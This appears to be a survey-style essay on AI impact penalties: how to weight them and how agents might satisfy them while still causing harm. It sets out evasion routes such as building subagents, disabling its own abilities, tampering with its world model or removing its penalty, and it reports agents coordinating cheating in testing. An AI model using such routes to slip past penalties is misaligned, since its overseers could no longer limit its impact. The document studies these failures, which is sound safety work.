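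Caution can also do harm. A robot that takes a longer route around a vase does little harm, but one that refuses to break a window to reach someone in a fire could do a lot. Designers also can't assume that a measure will only err on the side of caution. If the people who rate the plant's waste don't know that one of the chemicals is toxic, the measure will count it as harmless, and the agent will have a reason to produce it.

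Agreement about the size of an impact also leaves out whether the change is good or bad. Gandhi would presumably have agreed that ending a famine has a large impact too. Naiff and Goel suggest that the agent should avoid a high-impact action only when its value is low or very uncertain, as when it would restrain a person it suspects of planning a crime. This rule would let the agent end the famine, but the agent would again have to estimate value, which learning impact was meant to avoid.

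An impact measure can rely on some human values and still save most of the work of specifying them, provided the task is narrow enough for somebody to know which effects matter. The designer of a chemical plant needs only a list of toxic substances, and Zhang, Durfee and Singh's robot can act safely once someone has answered a few questions about carpets and doors. The saving is much smaller for a general-purpose assistant, which might affect almost anything.

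### Written rules for language models

Developers of general-purpose assistants can now also tell the model in words to avoid harmful side effects. A language model has already learned from its training text that poison is worse than oxygen and that people dislike losing their files, so it can judge which side effects are harmful without its developer having to define a baseline or a deviation measure.

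OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. The October version (OpenAI, 2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It lists "controlling side effects" and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce the harm from mistakes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says agents should fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

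The advice to ask about sensitive assumptions resembles the way Zhang, Durfee and Singh's robot questions its owner. But their robot can't change a feature without permission, because its planner excludes every route that would change it. A language model decides for itself whether a question is necessary, and a written rule doesn't guarantee that it will ask. The rule is far more flexible, however, because it lets an agent distinguish welcome side effects from harmful ones and applies to situations that no list of features covers.

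To test whether its models follow the rules in its Model Spec, OpenAI uses prompts that it released with *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The agent benchmarks give more direct evidence about side effects, though they tested instructions in the user's request rather than rules taught in training. A general instruction not to affect existing work helped only a little in tests by Xie and colleagues, while stating the permitted scope greatly reduced overreach in tests by Qu and colleagues. The two experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a general instruction can't yet replace explicit boundaries from the user.

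Many of the agents that Xie and colleagues tested had noticed the conflict beforehand, so ignorance of what matters can't be the whole explanation. An agent can recognize which effects are harmful without reliably acting on that knowledge.

In 2023, Naiff and Goel proposed having people rate the impact of a model's actions, training a separate classifier on those ratings, and using the classifier to train the model. The model would already know a lot about the world before this training, so it could connect its actions with their consequences and with the ratings. Naiff and Goel thought such general training might be harder to get around than separate rules against each kind of harmful output. They also warned that a model might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes, and they ran no experiment to test whether it would.

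## How heavy the penalty should be

A designer who has settled on a baseline and a deviation measure still has to choose the penalty weight λ. Too low a value permits side effects, and too high a value stops the agent from doing its task.

The right value also depends on the units of the task reward. Turner and colleagues point out that a designer who multiplies the task reward by 10 must also multiply λ by 10 to keep the same best policy. A value that worked in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to the right value in another.

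### Doubt about the task reward

Turner and colleagues loosely suggest that λ expresses how wrong the designer thinks the task reward might be. Lindner and colleagues give a Bayesian version, in which the penalty represents the designer's prior belief and λ controls how far the agent should move from it.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, turn this reading into a formula. Their agent doesn't know the true reward, only a range of possible ones. At each step there is a probability p that the designer reveals the true reward, and from then on the agent pursues it as well as it can. Until that happens, the agent does best by maximising

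average reward(s) − p/(1 − p) · average over R of [V_R(baseline) − V_R(s)]

The average of the possible rewards replaces the task reward, and the bracket is the attainable utility the agent has lost compared with a default policy. The weight λ is p/(1 − p). If the designer expects to correct the agent after about 100 steps, p is 0.01 and λ is about 0.01. λ rises to 0.11 if the correction is expected after 10 steps, and to 1 if it is expected after two.

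The penalty weight λ depends on how soon the agent will be corrected, while the designer's uncertainty about the true reward determines which rewards go into the averages. An agent that will never learn the true reward should have a λ of zero, however uncertain its designer is, because keeping a vase intact for later instructions is useful only if those instructions arrive.

The formula doesn't justify the penalties that researchers have tested. Its bracketed term can be negative, in which case the agent earns extra reward for gaining power. Nobody in the model can block the correction, but Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that a real agent might try. The baseline is also irrelevant in the formula, because the agent can't influence that term. The three researchers acknowledge that they haven't derived any existing penalty this way, and that choosing a baseline and deciding whether to count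 gains remain "more of an art than a science".

They also tested whether AUP helps an agent that receives a correction at step 10. Across 1,000 random "true" rewards, the AUP agent did better than an agent without a penalty 78% of the time in the Options gridworld, but only 49% of the time in Damage, a difference they couldn't explain. They fixed the weight λ at 0.01, so the experiment doesn't test the formula for choosing it.

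### The price of a limit

Designers may find it easier to state a limit on impact than a penalty weight. Suppose a plant must release at most 2 kg of waste per hour. The first kilogram allows production worth 8, the second adds 5 and the third adds 2. If the penalty per kilogram, λ, is between 2 and 5, the controller releases exactly 2 kg, because the third kilogram adds less value than the penalty subtracts. Lindner and colleagues describe λ as the Lagrange multiplier of an implied constraint, meaning the weight at which the penalised agent behaves as if it had to obey the limit.

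Training can set the penalty's weight, λ, automatically. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes methods that raise λ while the agent exceeds its limit and let it fall once the agent is safely below it. The agent keeps exceeding the limit if λ changes too slowly, and becomes too cautious if λ changes too strongly.

A fixed weight may not reproduce the limit. *CSPO* (2026) notes that a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, usually matches a limit exactly only as its weight goes to infinity. Going over by 0.01 kg gives a squared excess of 0.0001, so a small violation remains worthwhile at any ordinary weight. Designers often respond with very large weights, which can make the agent too cautious.

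The designer still has to choose a target when the penalty's weight adjusts automatically. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) trained a language model to give shorter answers, using a length penalty whose weight adjusted to the model's accuracy. When the target accuracy was too low, the weight climbed until the answers became so short that the model collapsed. When the target was too high, the weight quickly fell to zero and the answers stayed fairly long. A badly chosen limit on impact could cause the same two failures, though this experiment penalized length rather than impact.

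Overman and Bayati adjust λ, the weight of their penalty for language-model agents, while the agents are in use. Any method that raises λ in response to violations needs some violations to happen first, which is acceptable for spilled waste in a simulation but not for an irreversible catastrophe.

### Lowering the weight until the agent works

A designer could also set the penalty's weight, λ, by trial and error, starting with a value so high that the agent does nothing and lowering it until the agent begins to do its job. Armstrong and Levinstein think this is unsafe for a powerful AI.

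Suppose an AI can do nothing, follow a careful plan with a task utility of 0.7, or take over the world, with a task utility of 1 and an impact of 10. The designer starts with λ at 1 and halves it until something happens. The result depends on the impact of the careful plan:

| Impact of the careful plan | Values of λ at which the AI follows it | What happens as λ falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 to 0.7 | Careful plan at 0.5 |
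| 6 | 0.075 to 0.117 | Nothing at 0.125, takeover at 0.0625 |
| 8 | None | Nothing at 0.125, takeover at 0.0625 |

When the careful plan has an impact of 6, a useful range exists but the designer steps over it. Smaller steps would help, but nobody knows beforehand how small they need to be. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a designer who takes a million steps while the AI does nothing, and whose next step makes it dangerous. Lindner and colleagues add that this can happen with any fixed step size, and with other common ways of tuning such a number.

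When the careful plan has an impact of 8, no step size helps. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this the central failure, because in many cases even modest success may be incompatible with low impact. If people notice that the AI has done something, they may report and discuss it, and the news may affect economic policy or the future of AI research. If the AI can predict such effects, even its mildest useful action has a large impact. Chaotic effects could cause the same problem.

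Turner and colleagues are more optimistic. In Options, the side effect appeared only at small values of λ, and they conclude that a designer can "seemingly" lower λ until the agent becomes effective. The forum post *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*, which introduced their results, describes adjusting λ step by step in this way as supported by experiment.

This is weak evidence about the systems that worry Armstrong and Levinstein. A wide range of penalty weights works in Options, and a designer who lowers the weight too far can restart the simulation when the crate gets stuck in a corner, but couldn't start over if an AI took over the world.

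Lindner and colleagues suggest testing a penalty in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one. For example, a designer might run a trading system on historical data and then on deliberately extreme inputs. Any overshoot in setting the penalty then happens in a test. But the useful range of penalties depends on which plans are available, and an AI may have plans in the real world that weren't available in any test.

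### Why the task utility needs a ceiling

Armstrong and Levinstein cap the task utility, which limits how much impact success can justify. If the cap is 1, any plan with an impact above 1/λ is worse than doing nothing. At a λ of 0.2, the takeover in the example is worth 1 minus a penalty of 2, or −1.

They leave the penalty without a ceiling so that more damage always means a larger penalty. If it levelled off, an AI that had already reached the maximum could do further harm without being penalised for it. Some of their own formulas do level off, however. One measures the largest change in any probability and another the fraction of the evidence that an observer needs, and neither can exceed 1. With a measure like this, the penalty's weight, λ, must be above 1 for even the worst possible impact to outweigh a perfect success.

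They also want the AI to be able to get close to the ceiling fairly easily, which widens the useful range. If the careful plan in the example has a utility of 0.99 instead of 0.7, a takeover adds only 0.01. Even if the careful plan has an impact of 8, it is then best for any λ between 0.005 and 0.124, and the designer who halves λ reaches this range at 0.0625. The ceiling can't help if the careful plan has as much impact as the takeover.

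### Useful work from a low-impact AI

Armstrong and Levinstein's other answer is to keep the penalty heavy but exempt the effects that people want. They argue that we can describe these effects much more precisely than all the harm we fear.

The easiest version exempts the AI's output message, but this offers no protection against a dangerous message.

Another version exempts an announced success, such as a tenfold rise in the owners' fortune within a year. Without an exemption, if a chatbot replaced the AI whenever the AI was off, the AI would have the lowest impact by imitating the chatbot perfectly, which would make the AI useless.

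Making the announcement the AI's goal would be dangerous, because the AI could bring it about by fraud. Using it as a condition is safer, because the penalty uses it only to select the comparison worlds, which contain no AI to commit the fraud.

This approach works only if success has a reasonable chance of happening without the AI. A random stock pick might do well, but a random message will almost never contain a cure for cancer. If somebody announced a cure while the AI was off, the most likely explanation would be a mistake or a hoax. The penalty would then compare the AI's world with worlds that contain a hoax, so it would not guide the AI towards safe behaviour.

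Another proposal divides the work between two AIs. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and people want to aim a laser to deflect it. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, since saving the Earth is an enormous impact. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore have one AI, Alice, compute the x-coordinate and another, Bob, compute the y-coordinate:

1. Alice cares only about worlds in which Bob is off, even if she is almost certain that he is on.
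2. In those worlds the laser has no correct y-coordinate and misses, so giving the correct x-coordinate has little impact.
3. Alice therefore gives the correct x-coordinate, and by the same reasoning Bob gives the correct y-coordinate.
4. Both are in fact on, and the laser hits the asteroid.

If each AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to start, there is a 99.8% chance that both run. The penalty still discourages Alice from escaping or hiding something harmful in her coordinate, if the harm would occur even with Bob off. It doesn't cover harm that requires both of them.

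The method also fails if the AIs can observe each other. If a robot must act as though its partner were off but can see it moving, it would need a strange explanation for the movement, and nobody can say how it would behave. Armstrong and Levinstein consider having each AI learn general concepts of low impact, such as "don't take over the world", from the case where its partner is off, and apply them when the partner is on. But the rule "do nothing if the partner is off, start a nuclear war if it is on" also counts as low impact in the case the AI learned from. People find this rule absurdly artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to exclude all such rules.

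### When a penalty stops an agent from learning

These arguments concern an AI that has already found its best plan. An agent in training has to find one by trial and error, and a penalty can make it stop exploring before it has succeeded.

*RLVP* describes training a language model with 30 billion parameters to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. When training penalised every proof step that caused an error and gave no reward for finishing a proof, success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because the model could avoid the penalty by attempting nothing. When training also gave credit for progress, success still collapsed in two of the three runs but reached 100% in the other. Three reward schemes without a penalty avoided the collapse every time.

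An outcome reward makes the agent less likely to learn to do nothing, but it doesn't always help early in training. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all get the same outcome reward, so only the penalty distinguishes them. However small the penalty weight λ is, the attempts that broke the fewest rules then score best, and an agent that does nothing breaks none.

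The full method in *RLVP* has several safeguards against inaction:

- A fixed program subtracts λ for specific bad actions, such as running a destructive command, but never for a lack of progress.
- The agent keeps its reward for completing the task.
- The agent earns a credit for the proper alternative, such as reading a file before changing it.
- A few scripted demonstrations show the proper behaviour early in training, and the penalties and credits fade out once the agent reliably complies.

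On simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on the outcome broke a rule in nearly every episode. Agents trained with the full method almost never broke one and still completed most tasks.

On TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, a smaller model averaged 0.66 violations per episode with the penalty and 3.71 without it. With the penalty, it also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of four, so it wasn't avoiding violations by staying idle. It completed only about 10% of the tasks with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference within the noise, so the experiment can't show how much task performance a capable agent would lose.

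Penalties for breaking hand-chosen rules are much easier to tune than a general impact measure. The program checks actions against the rules without a baseline or a deviation measure. An agent can complete its task without breaking any rule, so its careful plan has a penalty of zero. In the takeover example, no λ would then be too high for an agent that already knew its best plan. A general impact measure, however, also penalises changes that the task requires, such as moving the box.

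Even avoidable penalties can lead an agent to stop acting during training. In a test of airline customer service, generic rules such as "confirm before calling" soon led the agent to stop making the risky calls. Rules taken from the airline's own policies prevented this, but agents trained with them did no better on average than those trained on the outcome alone.

False alarms may be a bigger obstacle for a general measure. Another customer-service test compared the fixed rules with the model's own judgement of when it had broken them. The model caught every violation, and only about 6% of the violations it reported were false alarms. Yet agents trained on its judgement completed no tasks, while agents trained on the fixed rules completed a third on average. Each method had only three runs, and the results with the fixed rules varied widely. But an impact measure that counts every large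 change would probably produce a far higher share of false alarms than 6%.

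## How an agent can satisfy the penalty and still do harm

A well-chosen weight helps only if the penalty rises when the agent does harm. Some plans have a low penalty because they change little, and others because the formula does not measure their effects. An agent that maximises the penalised reward has no reason to prefer the first kind.

### The subagent argument

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures what one particular agent could achieve. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) considers what happens if that agent builds another agent, which Armstrong calls a subagent. The penalty still refers to the original agent, so it doesn't directly count what the subagent can do.

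The clearest example is a gridworld in *Appendix*, a post from the same series. The agent earns its reward when a robot presses a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Special squares along the corridor give a robot the permanent ability to teleport anywhere, which represents becoming very powerful. To discourage this, the designer adds an auxiliary reward of 1 for pressing a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting. The agent's attainable utility rises as it gets closer to a special square.

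Let γ be 0.9. The agent starts two moves from a special square and could teleport to the red button on the third move, so its attainable utility is 0.9³, or 0.73. If it were one move closer, its attainable utility would be 0.81. With a heavy enough penalty, the agent always stays two moves away from the special squares. It zigzags down the corridor to the blue button and never learns to teleport, as the designer intended.

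Suppose the agent can build a subagent from nearby parts. The subagent, which can go anywhere, steps onto a special square and teleports to the blue button. The agent stays where it is, so its attainable utility remains 0.73 and its penalty remains zero.

### Lost and gained abilities

Let V_agent be the most the agent could earn from an auxiliary reward, given how the subagent's program responds to it. Let V_pair be the most they could earn if both pursued that reward. Then

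V_pair ≥ V_agent

because the pair could always do whatever the agent and the subagent would have done anyway. In the example, V_agent is 0.73 after the subagent learns to teleport, while V_pair is 0.9, since the subagent could press the red button on its next move.

A penalty on losses discourages the agent from letting V_agent fall below the baseline, and if V_agent stays above it, V_pair does too. A penalty on gains discourages the agent from letting V_agent rise, but V_pair can still be much higher. Armstrong proves this for penalties of this general form when the baseline is inaction from the start.

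The penalty on gains still has some effect. The agent can stand still while the subagent acts, so V_agent would rise if the subagent were about to press the red button. As a result, the penalty no longer restricts the ability to press the button, only the subagent's use of that ability.

This matters most for the worry about power, because the designer wanted to limit the agent's ability itself. It matters less for side effects, since a penalty on losses still applies if the agent breaks a vase. Armstrong therefore thinks the argument undermines the purpose of AUP much more than that of relative reachability.

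The baseline matters too. Once the subagent is running, the agent can do nothing for ever. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent's action is then the same as the no-op it is compared with, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does. The table gives Armstrong's results on whether a subagent lets the agent avoid each kind of penalty:

| What the penalty counts | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
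|---|---|---|
| Changes in listed features of the world | No | Yes |
| The agent's lost abilities | No | Yes |
| The agent's gained abilities | Mostly | Yes |

Inaction rollouts partly repair the stepwise baseline. When the agent switches on the subagent, the simulated future in which the agent then does nothing still contains the subagent, so the agent is penalized for the subagent's predicted effects. But a penalty on gains remains as weak as it is when the baseline is inaction from the start.

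### What the argument requires

To avoid a penalty on gains, the agent has to give up some control over the subagent. If it could order the subagent to press the red button, V_agent would rise, because giving that order would be one of the agent's options. Under a penalty on losses, however, the agent needs to keep control, because it can give its own legs to a subagent without losing measured ability only if the subagent would obey its orders.

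AUP penalizes both gains and losses in the agent's attainable utility, so the subagent has to keep it roughly constant. Armstrong compares this to someone who wants to hold little cash and spends it quickly, but keeps a bank card.

The agent must also be able to build the subagent without a large penalty. In the gridworlds this is easy, because the agent could still reach the red button just as quickly at every stage of construction. Elsewhere, building would probably use up resources, and the subagent would have to make up for their loss. The agent also has to meet these conditions for every auxiliary reward at once, which becomes harder as the designer adds more rewards. Armstrong expects a capable agent to succeed, partly because the penalty doesn't have to be zero. It only has to be lower than the penalty for doing the task directly, and almost any useful plan has some penalty.

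The agent may not need a subagent. In another of Armstrong's gridworlds, the agent disables its own ability to turn, and can then walk past the red button without ever becoming better able to reach it. Naiff and Goel add that an agent might persuade a person to act for it. All these cases are possible because the measure depends on what the agent could do later, and the agent can change that.

Armstrong uses a proof and some gridworlds worked out on paper to show that such plans can exist and can score well under the penalty. Only experiments could show whether a trained agent would find one.

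### Replies to the argument

When Turner first proposed AUP, he expected it to penalise an agent for creating a powerful successor about as much as for becoming powerful itself. After seeing Armstrong's example, he wrote in a comment on *Appendix* that the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power was the main remaining challenge in impact measurement. He suggested that a poor design choice caused the gap, and that fixing it wouldn't require a better account of human values.

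Turner's variant for superhuman agents, which uses the task reward as the only auxiliary reward, was partly an attempt at such a fix. A subagent that kept the agent from becoming better at its task would also defeat the agent's reason for building it. But Armstrong told Turner about a gap that someone else had found in the comparison with waiting. The agent could design the subagent so that finishing it one step late would lead to the same expected reward as finishing it on time. No step of the construction would then count as a gain, and afterwards the agent could do nothing and incur no penalty.

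Turner largely accepted this, and wondered whether any design could remove the incentive for an agent to restrict its own future actions. He also pointed out that earlier objections to AUP had looked fatal but turned out to be fixable. That is a fair reason not to give up on AUP, but a weak reason to expect this problem to be fixed. Turner conceded that the problem had remained despite every other improvement in the variant, which was some evidence that it was harder.

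A more direct repair would be to add the subagent's abilities to the agent's, but the designer would first have to define a subagent. Armstrong imagines a boulder rolling past the red button. The boulder's momentum keeps it from turning, just as a robot's program may keep the robot from turning. If the measure counts what the robot could do with a different program, it's unclear why it should not also count what the boulder could do if it "decided" to turn.

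One reader of Armstrong's post thought the formula fails because it doesn't distinguish subagents from people. In the reader's example, Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. Whether the parents are responsible depends on many facts, including Carl's age, and the reader expected a robust impact measure to need similar facts. Turner replied that responsibility was a distraction and that simple measures already worked in complex environments. The SafeLife experiments support the second claim for side effects. But an agent in SafeLife can only create and destroy cells, so the results are no evidence about agents that can build other agents.

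*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) starts from this definition and proposes penalising an agent for creating any agent that doesn't accept correction, or that might create others that don't. In its simplified model, the penalty doesn't reduce performance as long as nobody asks for a correction. The model assumes that the designer knows which actions create such agents. For the short term, the paper suggests approximating them as actions that train a neural network on a goal that resists correction. This would cover an obvious case, but an agent could also delegate to an existing program or to a person.

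### Measuring the world instead

Penalties on changes to the world avoid the subagent argument because they don't refer to any particular agent. If a penalty covers the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, as Armstrong and Levinstein suggest, a subagent that changes them adds as much to the penalty as the agent would by changing them itself. When the penalty is measured against their baseline, a world where the AI is never switched on, the agent gains nothing by delegating.

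Nayebi's adaptation of AUP is also a measure of this kind, because its auxiliary utilities score states of the world rather than what the agent could achieve from them. Nayebi extends the bound on rule-breaking to agents that create other agents, but the bound depends on the number of rounds, which limits how reassuring this is.

However, these measures miss power that an agent has gained but not yet used. An agent could build many subagents without penalty if doing so did not change the listed variables. The designer also has to choose the variables, whereas AUP was attractive partly because random auxiliary rewards seemed to work.

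The subagent argument removes much of this difference. When it holds, AUP's penalty on gains only stops the agent and its subagent from bringing about the outcomes that the auxiliary rewards describe. AUP then penalizes a list of changes, but one that nobody chose for that purpose. Thirty random rewards provide much less protection than the billions of varied features that Armstrong and Levinstein wanted.

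### How power weakens a penalty on lost options

A penalty on lost options survives the subagent argument, but it weakens as the agent gains power, as with the robot that controls a vase factory. In the room with two vases, the relative reachability penalty for breaking the first vase was 0.5. If the robot could replace the vase in five steps, with γ_r at 0.99, the penalty for the same damage would fall to about 0.02, roughly a twentieth as much.

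Naiff and Goel point out that the two problems combine. An agent can use a subagent to gain power without a penalty, then use that power to cause large changes while keeping its options open. The inequality between V_pair and V_agent guarantees only that the pair could replace the vase if they tried, not that they will or that the vase's owner could. The arithmetic follows from the definition of reachability, but the claim that capable agents would exploit it rests on an argument that no experiment has tested.

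### Errors in the agent's model

So far we have assumed that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions. In practice, it computes the penalty with its own model of the world, so mistakes in the model lead to mistakes in the penalty.

Suppose the box-carrying robot can try to squeeze past the vase on the straight path. With λ at 0.5, squeezing past is worth 0.73 − 1.22p, where p is the probability of breaking the vase on the way, and the detour is worth 0.59. If p is really 30%, squeezing past is worth only 0.36, and the robot should take the detour. But if the robot's model wrongly puts p at 5%, squeezing past appears to be worth 0.67. The robot then tries it and breaks the vase 30% of the time, even though the designer chose a good baseline, deviation measure and weight.

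*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies reversals of this kind. It calls two models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. When the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies, any two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them ranks every policy as equally good. Limiting the agent to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee that exploitability can be avoided.

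A reversal may be tiny, so this result alone doesn't imply much harm. The paper therefore also defines a version that tolerates small reversals, and derives a planning horizon within which larger ones can't occur. Limiting the horizon helps less with an impact measure than with an ordinary task, because a short horizon would leave out delayed effects, such as the falling vase, that designers added rollouts to catch.

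The theorems also hold the reward fixed and vary only the model's predictions. With an impact measure, a faulty model can change the penalty itself, because the agent uses the model to simulate the baseline. This could make things better or worse, since a mistake about the weather cancels out if the model makes it both with and without the agent's action, but a mistake about what the action does remains.

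An agent that compares thousands of plans will also tend to pick one whose penalty its model has underestimated, and searching through more plans makes this more likely. *Towards Safe World Models*, a 2026 survey, notes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, and that errors can build up over a long simulated sequence. These are general findings about planning with learned models, not results from testing an impact penalty.

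### When the model changes

Correcting the model can cause a different problem. Suppose a penalty counts intact vases, and the robot later learns to describe the room as particles. The designer or the robot then has to decide which arrangements of particles count as an intact vase. Several definitions might fit every vase the robot has seen but differ on whether to count a repaired vase or an exact copy. Naiff and Goel worry that the agent's concept of low impact could diverge from the human one in this way as the agent learns more.

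Their proposal to train a separate impact classifier is partly a response to this, because training the classifier needn't alter the model's understanding of the world. The approach would work less well for an agent that keeps learning after deployment.

Turner hoped that a capable agent could avoid the problem by using auxiliary rewards defined over its observations, such as camera pixels. These rewards don't depend on how the agent divides the world into objects. But the agent can influence its observations. Turner's list of ways to defeat AUP includes a device that shows the agent whatever keeps its attainable utilities constant.

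An agent might also deliberately change its model to make its predicted impact look low. Naiff and Goel think the incentive for this is even stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal. They don't discuss the fact that if the agent plans with the same model, distorting it will make its plans worse. The danger is therefore greatest when the agent can alter the part that estimates impact, such as a separate classifier, without affecting the rest. In 2023, Naiff and Goel found little research on changing or tampered models in connection with low impact, and they argue for their own claims without a proof or an experiment.

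### Agents that modify themselves

Reinforcement learning usually treats the agent as something outside its environment that sends in actions and receives observations. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers agents that are part of the world they reason about, as any real machine is. Even the reasoning of such an agent might create subsystems with different aims, and because the agent could change its own workings, it could remove its impact penalty.

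Armstrong and Levinstein argue that an agent that wants low impact has a reason to keep its penalty, because it can predict that a version of itself without the penalty would have a high impact. They don't find this argument fully reassuring. The agent computes the penalty from its own probability estimates. If its designers carelessly define those estimates as the output of a particular component, the agent could lower the penalty by altering that component or its inputs. Armstrong and Levinstein also hold that an agent will tend to change any goal that isn't a utility function, and their penalty isn't one.

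The subagent argument gives another reason for doubt. The modified agent is in effect a successor, and the original agent has a reason to keep its successor's impact low only if the measure includes what the successor does. A measure of changes in the world includes this, but a penalty on one agent's gained abilities might not. In Armstrong's most extreme example, the agent is boxed inside a subagent that has promised to obey it in circumstances that will never arise.

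Checking a modified agent from outside is also difficult. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent that an attacker has altered arbitrarily will ever break its safety rules. A check that covers only a fixed number of steps is possible in a reasonable amount of time. The proof should apply equally to an agent that has rewritten itself, since it depends on the resulting program and not on who wrote it. Designers could still allow only modifications that someone can check.

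### Many agents with a low impact each

Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. Suppose a town's reservoir holds 500 units of water, and 1,000 agents each try to take one unit. If any one agent had done nothing, the other 999 would still have emptied the reservoir and left the town without water. Each agent's penalty is therefore zero when measured against its own inaction.

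The problem is smaller when the agents' effects add up. If the reservoir held 2,000 units, each agent would lower the level by one unit and be penalized for it, so the penalties together would reflect the whole loss. The agents might still take too much if each only had to stay under its own limit.

The designer could instead compare the world with one in which none of the agents had run. Each agent would then be penalized for everything the others did. Once the other 999 had started taking water, an agent could barely lower its penalty by abstaining but could lower it by stopping them, so it would again have an incentive to interfere.

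Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. That should discourage the AIs from deliberately combining their effects, but the effects could still combine without any AI arranging it. Their scheme for deflecting an asteroid with two low-impact AIs depends on effects combining. They call the proposal a patch for one problem and would prefer a proof that no other problems remain.

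This concern is also an argument about possible systems, though agents that work in large numbers already exist. Agents coordinated their cheating during OpenAI's testing, which is a reason not to assume that agents with separate penalties will act independently, although the incident wasn't a test of impact penalties.
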